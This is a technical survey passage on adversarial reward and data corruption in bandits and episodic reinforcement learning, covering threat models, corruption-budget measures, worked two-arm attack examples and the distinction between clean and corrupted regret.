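# Adversarial corruption in reinforcement learning: threat models, corruption budgets and additive regret

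## Learning from rewards, and how a few false ones mislead a learner

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner finds out by trial and error which actions work best. After each action, the learner receives a number called the reward, and it uses past rewards to choose what to do next. The standard theory assumes that each reward is an independent random draw from a distribution that depends only on the action and the situation. Work on adversarial corruption keeps this assumption for most of the data but lets an adversary falsify some of what the learner sees, up to a total amount C, called the corruption budget. The aim is to design a learner whose losses grow only slowly as C grows.

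The motivating case is advertising. A platform that earns money per click can find out which ads people click on only by showing them. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes how click fraud exploits this. A bot keeps making the searches that trigger a certain ad and never clicks on it. The ad looks unpopular, the platform shows it less, and a competitor's ad takes the space. Fake reviews can do the same to a restaurant on a recommendation site. Misleading feedback can also arise without malice, as when construction next door makes a good restaurant look bad for a while. In all of these cases the great majority of the feedback is genuine, but with the standard algorithms the few false entries do not average out.

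### Bandits

Showing one ad per page view and waiting for a click is an example of a multi-armed bandit, a name that comes from slot machines. There are K actions, or arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner picks one arm and sees a reward between 0 and 1 for that arm alone. What the other arms would have paid stays hidden. Each arm a has a fixed mean reward μ(a), which the learner does not know. Write μ* for the highest mean. The gap of an arm, Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), is then what one pull of it costs on average. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines regret as the sum of these costs over the arms a₁, a₂, … that the learner actually plays:

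R(T) = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)).

A learner that spends 100 rounds on an arm with gap 0.1 has a regret of 10. Learning here means that regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round goes to zero. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner is still making the same mistake at the end. The means in the formula are those of the clean rewards, before any corruption.

A platform with a million ads cannot try each one thousands of times. The linear bandit model describes each arm, here an ad, by a vector x of d features and assumes that its mean reward is the inner product ⟨θ, x⟩ for one unknown vector θ. A click on one ad then gives information about other ads with similar features, and the difficulty depends on d instead of the number of arms K.

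### States, episodes and stored data

In a bandit, today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options. When a doctor treats a patient over several visits it plainly does, and the usual model for this is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP). An episode lasts H steps, the horizon. At each step the learner observes one of S states, takes one of A actions, receives a reward, and moves to a next state, which chance selects according to transition probabilities that depend on the current state and action. After H steps the episode ends and a new one begins. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each state and step, and its value V^π is the total reward it collects per episode on average. With V* for the value of the best policy and πₜ for the policy in episode t, regret over T episodes is

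R(T) = Σₜ (V* − V^πₜ).

An MDP with one state and one step is a bandit. In a general MDP, the learner must also learn the transitions, so an adversary can falsify those too.

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) defines a linear MDP as one in which the expected reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in a known d-dimensional feature vector φ(s, a). An ordinary MDP with S states and A actions is the special case d = SA, in which each state–action pair has its own coordinate.

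Sometimes the learner does not get to act. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials and online education as examples, because people are part of the environment, nobody has a good simulator of them, and an untrained algorithm's early experiments could hurt them. Offline learning instead uses a fixed dataset, such as N episodes recorded while doctors treated patients as usual. The learner makes no sequence of choices, so there is no regret to add up. It outputs one policy π̂, which is judged by its suboptimality V* − V^π̂.

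Offline results depend heavily on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the states and actions that a good policy would visit. According to Yin and colleagues, arguably the weakest workable condition is that, for at least one optimal policy, the data include every state–action pair the policy reaches. If the hospital never prescribed the best drug, more records from that hospital will not help.

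### Confidence intervals, elimination and optimism

Nearly all the algorithms in this field rest on the same statistical tool. Suppose a learner has pulled an arm n times and seen an average reward of μ̂. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the average of independent bounded draws can stray from the true mean. In the form that Slivkins uses, the mean lies within

μ̂ ± r(n), where r(n) = √(2 log T / n),

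except with probability at most 2/T⁴ (the logarithm is the natural one). For T = 1,000,000, a hundred pulls give a radius of 0.53, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. Ten thousand pulls give 0.053. The failure probability is so small that one can add it up over all arms and all rounds and still conclude that every interval is correct at once with probability at least 1 − 2/T². The rest of the analysis can then forget about chance.

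Arm elimination uses the intervals to throw arms away. The learner plays the remaining arms in turn and drops arm a for good as soon as some other arm a′ satisfies

μ̂(a) + r(n) < μ̂(a′) − r(n),

that is, as soon as the most favourable reading of a is worse than the least favourable reading of a′.

An optimistic algorithm keeps every arm as a candidate. In each round, UCB1 plays the arm with the largest upper limit μ̂(a) + r(n(a)), where n(a) is the number of times it has played a. An arm's upper limit can be the largest because its average is high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and both are good reasons to play it. If the intervals are correct, the chosen arm's upper limit is at least as high as the best arm's, which is at least μ*. The chosen arm's true mean is at most 2r(n) below its own upper limit. Its gap is therefore at most 2r(n), so UCB1 plays an arm with gap Δ at most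 about 8 log(T)/Δ² times.

The linear version, LinUCB, adds a bonus in the same way. It plays the x that maximises

⟨θ̂, x⟩ + α‖x‖_{V⁻¹},

where θ̂ is a regression estimate of θ, the number α sets the width of the confidence set, and V is a matrix that accumulates xxᵀ over the arms played so far. The second term is large when x points in a direction that past choices have barely explored.

Optimism also carries over to MDPs, where the learner follows the policy with the highest plausible value. Elimination does not carry over so easily. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, prove that a naive version, which picks at random among the actions not yet eliminated, can have regret exponential in H. If the only good state lies behind H particular choices in a row, random choices among A actions find it about once in A^H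 episodes. Offline learners judge a policy by the lower end of its interval instead, because they cannot collect new data to check an optimistic estimate.

### What is achievable on clean data

Each pull of an arm with gap Δ adds Δ to the regret, and both elimination and UCB1 pull it on the order of log(T)/Δ² times, so the regret from that arm is of order log(T)/Δ. This bound is very good when the gap is large but of little use when the gap is tiny, because it grows without limit as the gap shrinks. An arm with a tiny gap adds little regret even if the learner plays it in every round. The worst case lies in between, at gaps of about √(K/T), which Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, call the prototypical hard instance. There the regret is of order √(KT), and no algorithm can do better on every instance. UCB1 (2002) comes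 within a factor √(log T) of this. Audibert and Bubeck removed that factor in 2010, so only constants remain to improve.

For linear bandits, the classical regret guarantee for LinUCB, from 2011, is d√T·log T, while the lower bound is d√T. Recent papers reduce or remove the extra logarithm for particular shapes of the action set. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025), in *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids*, match the lower bound up to a constant when the arms form an ellipsoid. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, reduce LinUCB's own guarantee by a factor of √(log T), up to still smaller terms, when the boundary of the action set is smooth and curved everywhere.

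For MDPs with finitely many states and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the regret rate is √(SAH³T), ignoring logarithms. An algorithm from 2017 reached this rate, but only after a warm-up of about S³AH³ episodes, which is ten billion with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, removed the warm-up, and their bound matches the lower bound for every T. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, still treats the equivalent figure, SAH³/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy, as settled. The newest progress concerns MDPs whose transitions are the same at every step. For these, with rewards scaled to total at most 1 per episode, *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) reduces the leading term to √(SAT), which doesn't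 depend on H, but requires a warm-up of order S⁸A³. For linear MDPs, He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, reach d√(H³T), which later work can improve by little more than logarithmic factors. Logarithmic regret is possible in MDPs too when the gaps between actions are large.

In offline learning, the learned policy's suboptimality shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the dataset. Yin and colleagues give √(H³Sκ/N) as the best possible rate for finite MDPs, where κ is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state–action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. Poor coverage makes κ large, so the learner needs more data to reach the same suboptimality.

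### Two arms and a million rounds

A regret of log(T)/Δ means that the learner decides early, from a small sample, and then acts on that decision for the rest of the run. This is desirable on clean data, but it also lets an adversary mislead the learner by corrupting only a few early rewards.

In this example, two arms give rewards of 0 or 1, with means 0.6 and 0.5, and T = 1,000,000. The learner alternates between them and applies the elimination rule above. After n pulls of each arm, the radius is √(2 log T / n), or about √(27.6/n). The learner eliminates the arm with the lower average once the two averages differ by more than twice this radius.

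Without an adversary, the averages differ by about 0.1. Solving 0.1 = 2√(27.6/n) gives n ≈ 11,050. The learner pulls the worse arm that many times, losing 0.1 each time, for a regret of about 1,100. After that it plays the better arm and adds no more regret.

If an adversary sets every reward of the better arm to zero from the first round, that arm's average is 0 and the other arm's is about 0.5. The equation becomes 0.5 = 2√(27.6/n), so n ≈ 443. Four in ten of the better arm's rewards would have been zero anyway, and changing a 1 to a 0 uses one unit of corruption, so the adversary uses 0.6 × 443, or about 266 units. Random variation in the worse arm's rewards typically changes this total by about a tenth. After 886 rounds the learner discards the better arm and plays the worse one for the remaining 999,114. The regret is just under 100,000, about ninety times the regret on clean data.

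The adversary can stop after round 886, because the learner never pulls the better arm again and so gets no uncorrupted rewards from it to correct its estimate. In their 2018 paper, Lykouris and colleagues identify this as the basic flaw of elimination, because corrupting on the order of log T early steps is enough to cause it and the learner cannot recover. The upper end of the better arm's interval was 0.25 while its true mean was 0.6, because Hoeffding's inequality covers draws from the arm's own distribution and the corrupted rewards were not such draws. Intervals that miss the true value can do the same damage without an adversary. Ben Yahmed and colleagues construct a linear bandit on a polygon where LinUCB, run on clean data with too narrow a confidence width, has regret proportional to T with constant probability.

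In this example, the attack does far less damage if it comes later. Suppose the adversary holds back the same 266 units until each arm has 10,000 pulls. The better arm's average then drops by less than 0.03 and stays well above 0.5. The learner needs about 15,900 pulls of each arm, instead of 11,050, to determine which is better. The extra regret is roughly 490, or less than 2 per unit of corruption, compared with more than 370 when the attack comes first.

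An adversary that also sets the worse arm's rewards to 1 needs only about 122 units of corruption instead of 266, over about 111 pulls of each arm. UCB1 never discards an arm, but it does no better. After the adversary has set the better arm's reward to 0 on 111 pulls, using about 67 units, that arm's upper limit is just below 0.5. The worse arm's upper limit stays at or above its true mean of 0.5 as long as its confidence interval contains that mean, so UCB1 does not pull the better arm again within the million rounds. Every learner whose regret is logarithmic without corruption shares this weakness in some form.

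A longer run does not help the learner. Over a billion rounds instead of a million, the attack on the elimination rule needs about 398 units of corruption instead of 266, because the amount needed grows with log T. The regret grows in proportion to T, reaching about 100 million.

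## Threat models: what the adversary changes, when it acts and how its budget is counted

The adversary in the two-arm example falsified only rewards. It knew which arm the learner would pull next, and only changes to rewards that the learner saw counted toward its budget. Papers on corruption differ on each of these points. Two theorems can both give regret bounds of order √T + C but assume different adversaries, and their values of C for the same attack can differ by a factor of a hundred.

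### What the adversary changes

Most bandit papers let the adversary change only rewards. When arms have feature vectors that vary from round to round, the adversary can falsify those too. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) covers both attacks. In a reward attack, the adversary adds some amount to the reward after the learner has chosen an arm. In a context attack, it alters the round's feature vectors (the context) before the learner chooses, so the learner picks an arm using the altered vectors but receives that arm's true reward. In *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), the adversary can do both at once. It selects at most C rounds and, before the learner chooses in those rounds, replaces the context and the rewards of all arms with arbitrary ones.

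Some learners get no numerical reward. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the learner receives one binary preference label per episode. The adversary sees the clean label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C labels. The learner cannot request a second label for the same episode to check for a flip.

In an MDP the adversary can also change the transitions. A false reward misstates what one step was worth, while a false transition moves the learner to another state. The rewards there may be genuine, but the learner will credit them to an action that normally leads somewhere else. The 2019 paper by Lykouris and colleagues allows the most drastic version, in which a corrupted episode runs on an arbitrary MDP with its own starting states, transitions and rewards, which may differ from step to step.

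In the offline setting, the adversary edits stored records. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and the adversary may rewrite all four, usually in up to a fraction ε of the dataset. Even the recorded actions may therefore be wrong, whereas an online learner knows which actions it took.

### When the adversary acts

A weak adversary has to commit to its corruption before the learner draws its action, as in the 2018 bandit model of Lykouris and colleagues.

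1. The learner assigns a probability to each arm.
2. Every arm generates a clean reward.
3. The adversary sees these probabilities, the clean rewards and everything that happened in earlier rounds. It fixes a corrupted reward for every arm.
4. The learner draws an arm from its probabilities and sees that arm's corrupted reward.

This adversary is weak only by comparison. It sees clean rewards that the learner never sees, and the only thing it doesn't know is the outcome of the learner's random draw.

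A strong adversary has that too. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) sets out the order of events.

1. The learner assigns a probability to each action and draws one.
2. That action generates a clean reward, noise included.
3. The adversary sees the action and the clean reward, and chooses an amount cₜ to add.
4. The learner sees only the sum.

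*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) used the same order and also let the adversary know the true parameter θ.

The order in which the learner and adversary act matters only if the learner randomises. The elimination rule in the two-arm example alternates between the arms, so a weak adversary can predict every pull, corrupt only the better arm's pulls and use the same 266 units as a strong adversary. If the learner instead chooses between the arms by a fair coin, it still takes about 886 rounds to collect 443 pulls of each. A weak adversary must set the better arm's reward to zero in all 886 rounds because it cannot predict the coin, and this uses 0.6 × 886, or about 532 units. A strong adversary sees the result of the coin flip before acting, so it still uses about 266. With K arms drawn uniformly, a weak adversary uses K times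 as much as a strong one.

The ratio grows further when the learner pulls the attacked arm less and less often. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that lowers the best arm's reward below the runner-up's mean whenever the learner pulls the best arm. Against a learner with logarithmic regret, a strong adversary can do this with total corruption of order log T. A weak adversary must change the best arm's reward in all T rounds to get the same effect.

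In an MDP, the learner commits to a whole policy per episode, so the adversary could act at more points. In the 2019 model of Lykouris and colleagues, the learner announces a randomised policy, the adversary decides whether and how to corrupt the episode, and the learner then draws the policy it will follow. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, also study an adversary that acts after seeing the draw, or that observes each state and action during the episode. At the other extreme, Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, assume that the environment fixes all T episodes in advance, knowing the learner's algorithm but none of its random choices.

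The names for these adversaries are not standard. Wang and colleagues call the adversary of the 2018 model "medium" and reserve "weak" for one that fixes everything before the first round. They also use "corruption" when the adversary moves first and "attacks" when it moves second. Chen and colleagues call these two kinds "non-cheated" and "cheated". Comparing results therefore requires checking the protocol in each paper instead of relying on the label.

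### Adding up the changes to rewards

In round t, the adversary changes the reward of action a by cₜ(a), and the learner takes action aₜ. Researchers use five different totals to measure the corruption.

| Measure | Formula | What the adversary pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted rounds or episodes | number of t with any change | one unit per round, however small the change |
| Sum on the chosen action, C | Σₜ \|cₜ(aₜ)\| | what the learner actually saw |
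| Sum of per-round maxima, C∞ | Σₜ maxₐ \|cₜ(a)\| | the largest change to any action |
| Root-mean-square measure | √(T·Σₜ cₜ²) | large changes more than small ones |
| Uniform measure | T·max cₜ | the largest change in any round, as if it happened in every round |

Papers usually write C for whichever sum fits their adversary. Where both sums appear, C is the sum of changes to the chosen action and C∞ is the sum of maxima. In the last two rows, cₜ is the largest change to any action in round t, though some papers use a root-mean-square measure that counts only the chosen action.

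Papers also differ on whether cₜ(a) is the change to the reward drawn from the arm, as in the 2018 model, or the change to the arm's mean reward, as in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021). For simple attacks, both definitions give the same total on average. For example, setting a 0-or-1 reward with mean 0.6 to zero adds an average of 0.6 per round to the total under either definition.

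The measures come in a fixed order:

C ≤ C∞ ≤ √(T·Σₜ cₜ²) ≤ T·max cₜ.

The first inequality holds because the change to one action is at most the largest change to any action. The second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σₜ cₜ)² ≤ T·Σₜ cₜ². The third replaces every cₜ with the largest one. If no single change exceeds 1, then cₜ² ≤ cₜ, so the root-mean-square measure is at most √(T·C∞). C∞ is then also at most the number of corrupted rounds.

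Limiting the size of each change loses little generality. If an arm's rewards never exceed 1, an observed reward of 1,000 is clearly corrupted, and Wei and colleagues point out that the learner can clip any such observation to the nearest plausible value. A very large corruption then does no more harm than one that stays within the plausible range.

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) add in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that the root-mean-square measure on the chosen action can be larger or smaller than C∞. If the adversary corrupts only an arm that the learner never pulls, C∞ can reach T while the chosen-action measure is zero. If it changes the chosen arm's reward by 1 in a single round, C∞ is 1 and the chosen-action measure is √T.

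How the adversary spreads its changes over time determines how much the choice of measure matters. In the table below, T = 10,000 and each change applies equally to all actions, so C and C∞ are equal.

| Attack | Corrupted rounds | Sum | Root-mean-square | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round by 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 rounds by 1 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 rounds by 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
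| All rounds by 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ignoring constants, a guarantee of √T plus the sum is 200 for each of the last three attacks, since they have the same sum. A guarantee of √T plus the root-mean-square measure is 1,100 when the adversary concentrates its changes in 100 rounds and 200 when it spreads them evenly. A guarantee of √T plus the uniform measure exceeds T in the first two rows, so it is vacuous there.

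A bound can therefore look additive when it is multiplicative. If 100 rounds are each changed by 1, the root-mean-square measure equals √(CT), so a bound that adds this measure to √T becomes √T + √(CT), which is multiplicative. Wei and colleagues introduce the measure so that one analysis covers both corrupted data and slightly wrong models, and they tell the reader to interpret it as √(CT) when comparing with earlier work. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022) make this correction in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* when they compare their own bound, which uses a plain sum, with that of Wei and colleagues.

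The number of corrupted rounds is misleading in the opposite case, the evenly spread attack, where it is 10,000 and every other measure is 100. Lykouris and colleagues counted corrupted episodes in 2019. Chen and colleagues objected and used the magnitudes of the corruptions instead.

### Counting changes to transitions

The size of a change to the transitions is a distance between the original and corrupted probability distributions over next states. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. Suppose an action normally leads to state x with probability 0.9 and to state y with probability 0.1, and the adversary changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The L1 distance is then 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Its largest possible value is 2, which occurs when no next state is possible under both distributions.

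Chen and colleagues charge each episode, at every step h, for the state–action pair with the largest distance:

cₜ = Σₕ max₍ₛ,ₐ₎ ‖Pₜ(·|s, a, h) − P(·|s, a)‖₁,

where P is the clean transition function and Pₜ the one in force during episode t. They keep a separate total for rewards, because corrupted transitions cause most of the difficulty. An episode can add at most 2H to the transition total, and T episodes at most 2HT. An episode that the adversary replaces entirely thus counts as 1 in the episode count of 2019 and as up to 2H here, so a theorem that looks better by a factor of H may only be using a different unit.

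Jin and colleagues use the same distance without assuming a clean transition function. Their total is the distance from the transitions of all T episodes to the single transition function that fits them best. If the transitions never change, the total is zero.

The Bellman-operator measure puts rewards and transitions into one number. The Bellman operator 𝒯 takes a guess V of what each state is worth and computes what each action is worth if the guess is right:

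(𝒯V)(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a)·V(s′).

Corruption in episode t changes the operator 𝒯 to 𝒯ₜ. Wei and colleagues scale rewards so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. They define the corruption in episode t as H times the largest value of |(𝒯V − 𝒯ₜV)(s, a)| over all state–action pairs and all guesses V between 0 and 1. In the example with x and y, this difference is largest when V is 1 for one state and 0 for the other, where it equals 0.3.

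That is half the L1 distance. In general, the largest change in the Bellman operator at a single state–action pair is |Δr| + ½‖ΔP‖₁, where Δr is the change in the mean reward and ΔP the change in the transition probabilities. This is a sum because the worst-case guess V can always be chosen so that the two effects add instead of cancel. For one pair, the Bellman measure and the two separate totals therefore carry nearly the same information, differing only by constants and factors of H.

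A larger difference is which state-action pairs count toward the budget. Wei and colleagues count the largest corruption at any pair in the MDP, whether or not the learner visits it, while Ye and colleagues count corruption only at the pairs the learner visits. Their adversary can therefore plan drastic changes to states the learner rarely reaches and use budget only when the learner reaches them, just as a strong adversary in a bandit uses budget only for the arm the learner pulls.

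### Stronger adversary or smaller measure

Wang and colleagues warn that the inequality C ≤ C∞ makes the two adversaries look more alike than they are. In their view the models differ fundamentally, because a strong adversary moves after the learner and so defeats randomisation. Liu and colleagues show that the two models can be defined with the same order of moves, so that they differ only in how corruption is counted.

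Their argument starts from a strong adversary in round t, which has some rule for responding to each action the learner might take. The rule depends only on what happened before round t, so the adversary can write it down before the learner moves, as a list giving the change in reward cₜ(a) for each action a. Once the learner plays aₜ, the adversary applies the entry for aₜ. The learner sees the same rewards as before, and |cₜ(aₜ)| still counts toward the budget. Conversely, a strong adversary can carry out any list fixed in advance by looking up the entry once it sees the action. A strong adversary is therefore equivalent to one that commits to a list before the learner moves, with only the entry it uses counting toward the budget. Over all rounds, these amounts add up to C.

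A weak adversary commits to a ceiling on the change before it sees the action. This corresponds to a list of changes, one for each action, with no entry above the ceiling. The total corruption, C∞, counts the largest entry in each list, whether or not the learner picks that action. If the adversary also sees the clean reward before making the change, the list needs an entry for every combination of action and clean reward, but the reasoning is otherwise the same.

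Both papers are right about the facts. In Wang and colleagues' attack on the best arm, the adversary's list of changes is the same in every round: it lowers the best arm's reward if the learner pulls that arm. Adding up the entries actually used gives a total of order log T, while adding up the largest entry in each round gives a total of order T. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the order of moves.

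Since C ≤ C∞, any regret bound stated in terms of C also holds against a weak adversary, while a bound in terms of C∞ guarantees little against a strong one. A deterministic learner gets no benefit from facing a weak adversary, because the adversary can compute aₜ in advance and set all other entries on the list to zero, which makes C∞ equal to C. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that no deterministic algorithm for linear bandits can have a better guarantee in terms of C∞ than the best possible one in terms of C. Several earlier algorithms, including the elimination method of Bogunovic and colleagues, are deterministic and therefore cannot achieve the optimal C∞ rate.

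### Models that resemble corruption

In a fully adversarial bandit, an adversary picks every reward, and the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best single arm in hindsight. The regret is then of order √(KT). The learner can't count on the logarithmic regret that fixed mean rewards allow, because the model assumes no pattern in the rewards. Bogunovic and colleagues describe the adversary's budget in that literature as "all-or-nothing", even in the work on algorithms that do well in both extremes. A corruption model lets the budget vary continuously between none and everything.

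In MDPs, a limit on how much the adversary can change the transitions is nearly necessary. As Jin and colleagues recount, a learner can keep its regret of order √T when an adversary chooses all the rewards, as long as the transitions stay fixed. If the transitions are also arbitrary, a 2021 lower bound shows that regret is at least of order min{T, √(2ᴴT)}. With H = 20 steps per episode, this minimum equals T for about the first million episodes. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) gives a rate of √((SA)ᴴT) when the learner must compete with policies that remember the whole episode.

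Another related line of work studies changing environments, where the rewards and transitions may switch from time to time and the learner often has to keep up with the best current policy instead of the best fixed one. Lykouris and colleagues observe that corruption is a special case of this model in which each corrupted episode causes two switches, one into the false environment and one back.

Model misspecification means that the learner's assumptions are slightly wrong, with no adversary involved. For example, the true mean rewards f(a) may not be linear but stay within some distance of a linear function. Mathematically, one can treat the linear function as the clean reward and the deviation as corruption, and Ye and colleagues note that corruption includes misspecification as a special case. Under misspecification, though, the observed rewards are real and the "clean" ones exist only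 in the model. The deviation is also the same in every round, which is why this literature states its results in the uniform measure. As the table above shows, that measure loses nothing when every round has the same change.

One kind of misspecification shows what the sum on the chosen action is good for. Liu and colleagues suppose that the error for each action is at most ρ times that action's gap, so the linear model is accurate for good actions and may be far off for bad ones. Adding up over the actions played, the total error C is at most ρ times the regret R. If an algorithm guarantees R ≤ α√T + βC, then, leaving some technical steps aside,

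R ≤ α√T + βρR,

and for βρ ≤ ½ this gives R ≤ 2α√T. The corruption term has disappeared. With C∞ the argument would fail, because the error of the worst action would count in every round. For linear bandits β is of order d, so the argument works for ρ up to about 1/d. Liu and colleagues also give a specialised algorithm that works up to about 1/√d, and they prove that for noticeably larger ρ no algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T.

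Heavy-tailed noise also produces extreme observations, but these come from the arm's own distribution and don't depend on what the learner is about to do. A suitable average of enough observations therefore still approaches the true mean. Robust UCB, a 2013 algorithm, uses such averages to handle unbounded rewards with bounded variance. Lykouris and colleagues point out that it does not withstand an adaptive adversary. The algorithm is deterministic, so the adversary knows when it will next pull the best arm and can falsify exactly those rewards.

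In Huber's model from robust statistics, each observation is false with some small probability η. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) bases its model of corrupted rewards on this one. Bogunovic and colleagues discuss a related rule, under which at most a share η of the rewards seen so far may be false at any time. Unlike a total budget, this rule prevents the adversary from concentrating its corruption at the start. With η = 1%, it may falsify 8 of the first 886 rewards in the two-arm example, far too few to make the learner discard the better arm. A total budget of 1% of a million rounds is 10,000 units, nearly forty times what that attack needs, and the adversary can use it all at the start. An algorithm that tolerates the total budget also tolerates the share rule, but the reverse need not be true.

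Robust Markov decision processes address a different worry, which is that the environment after training will not be the one the learner trained in. The designer specifies a set of transition functions that might turn out to be true, and looks for the policy whose worst value over this set is highest:

max over π of min over P of V^π computed with P.

Work on robust MDPs usually assumes that the data are uncorrupted but that the environment the policy will face is uncertain. Under corruption, the data are unreliable, but the policy will face the clean environment. The best policy can therefore differ between the two settings. A robust MDP may favour a cautious action that never does very badly over the action with the highest value in the original environment, whereas a learner that withstands corruption should still find the highest-value action.

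### Why adversarial linear rewards do not cover corruption

Algorithms for adversarial linear bandits handle a reward vector θₜ that an adversary changes in every round. Di and Gu give two reasons why corruption cannot be treated as one more change to θₜ and handled by the same algorithms unchanged.

The corruption need not be linear in the action. For example, with the actions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), the reward of the third action is the average of the other two under any vector θ. If the clean rewards of the first two are 0.6 and 0.4, the third is 0.5. An adversary that reports 0 for the third action and leaves the other two alone produces rewards that no vector could produce. Changing θ to θₜ cannot do this, because it adds ⟨θₜ − θ, a⟩ to the reward of each action a, which is linear in a.

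This obstacle is absent in an ordinary multi-armed bandit, where each arm has its own coordinate and every list of changes is therefore linear. The other reason still applies, because the regret in question uses the clean rewards. In the earlier example with means 0.6 and 0.5, a strong adversary can report 0 whenever the learner pulls the better arm. An algorithm for adversarial rewards treats these reports as the true rewards and keeps its regret on them near √(KT), or about 1,400 over a million rounds. Each pull of the better arm appears to earn 0.5 less than the other arm, so the learner makes at most about 2,800 such pulls, and the adversary uses 0.6 × 2,800, or about 1,700 units of its budget. Measured with clean rewards, the learner loses 0.1 in almost every round, for a total regret just under 100,000.

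The algorithm's regret guarantee holds, but only for the corrupted rewards. Converting it to a guarantee for clean rewards means adding the changes planned for the better arm in all million rounds, including those in which the learner did not pull it. These changes total 600,000 units and count towards C∞, although the adversary used only 1,700 units of its budget. Against a weak adversary, the conversion adds only C∞ to the regret bound, and Liu and colleagues note that standard algorithms for adversarial bandits achieve √(KT) + C∞ without modification. A strong adversary requires a new approach.

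### One false reward among many learners

All of these measures assume a single learner. Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, considers N agents that pull the same K arms and exchange messages after every round, while one adversary has a budget C for the whole team. Shi multiplies the amount by which the adversary changes each reward by the number of separate estimates that include that reward, and calls the sum the effective corruption. If the agents broadcast every reward and each averages all the rewards it receives, a false reward enters N averages, and the effective corruption is N·C. It is only C if the agents share running totals and all act on one common average, or if they tell each other only which arm looks best.

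In the two-arm example, one false reward can have the effect of N when N agents pool their rewards. Suppose ten agents apply the elimination rule to their pooled averages. They reach 443 pulls of each arm after about 89 rounds. By then the adversary has used roughly 266 units of its budget, and all ten agents permanently discard the better arm. If each agent had learned alone, the adversary would have needed 266 units for each, or 2,660 in total, which is ten times as much.

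This calculation comes out the same whether the agents broadcast raw rewards or running totals. Dividing the team's total by its number of pulls gives the same average that each agent would compute from the raw rewards, so with the same confidence intervals the agents make the same choices and have the same regret. Shi nevertheless derives a corruption penalty that is N times larger for raw rewards than for totals, and states a matching lower bound. The difference seems to come from counting ten identical averages as ten estimates in one case and as one in the other, and from the wider confidence intervals that the higher count requires. An agent that receives all the raw rewards can add them up itself, so it is at no disadvantage unless it uses them badly.

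## Regret against clean or corrupted rewards

Two theorems about the Hedge algorithm seem to contradict each other. In each round, Hedge picks one of K options at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially in each option's past losses, and then observes the losses of all K options. Amir and colleagues proved in 2020 that its regret is of order log(K)/Δ + C∞, where Δ is the smallest gap. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proved a bound of order log(K)/Δ + √(C∞·log(K)/Δ). If log(K)/Δ is 100 and C∞ is 10,000, the first expression is 10,100 and the second is 1,100. Ito also notes that the 2020 bound is tight, so a better analysis could not reduce it to the smaller figure.

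Both theorems are correct, because they bound different quantities. Amir and colleagues measure regret with the clean rewards, and Ito measures it with the corrupted ones.

### The two regrets and the distance between them

Let rₜ(a) be the clean reward of arm a in round t, so that the corrupted reward is rₜ(a) + cₜ(a). The clean regret is the one defined at the start, averaged over chance:

clean regret = E Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)).

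The corrupted regret makes the same comparison with the rewards as the adversary left them:

corrupted regret = maxₐ E Σₜ [rₜ(a) + cₜ(a) − rₜ(aₜ) − cₜ(aₜ)].

The arm a that attains this maximum need not have the highest clean mean. If the adversary makes a mediocre arm look best over the whole run, corrupted regret compares the learner with that arm.

The appropriate regret depends on whether the corruption changed the rewards themselves or only the learner's observations of them. A fake review changes the platform's records but not the food, so the platform should care about clean regret. If construction noise next door spoils dinner for a month, the bad ratings are accurate, and corrupted regret counts the evenings of the people the platform sent there at their actual value. Ito makes the same distinction for expert forecasts. The learner suffers the corrupted losses if someone tampers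 with the forecasts themselves, but the clean losses if someone tampers only with the learner's view of them.

For any fixed comparison arm a, the corrupted regret exceeds the clean regret by the average of

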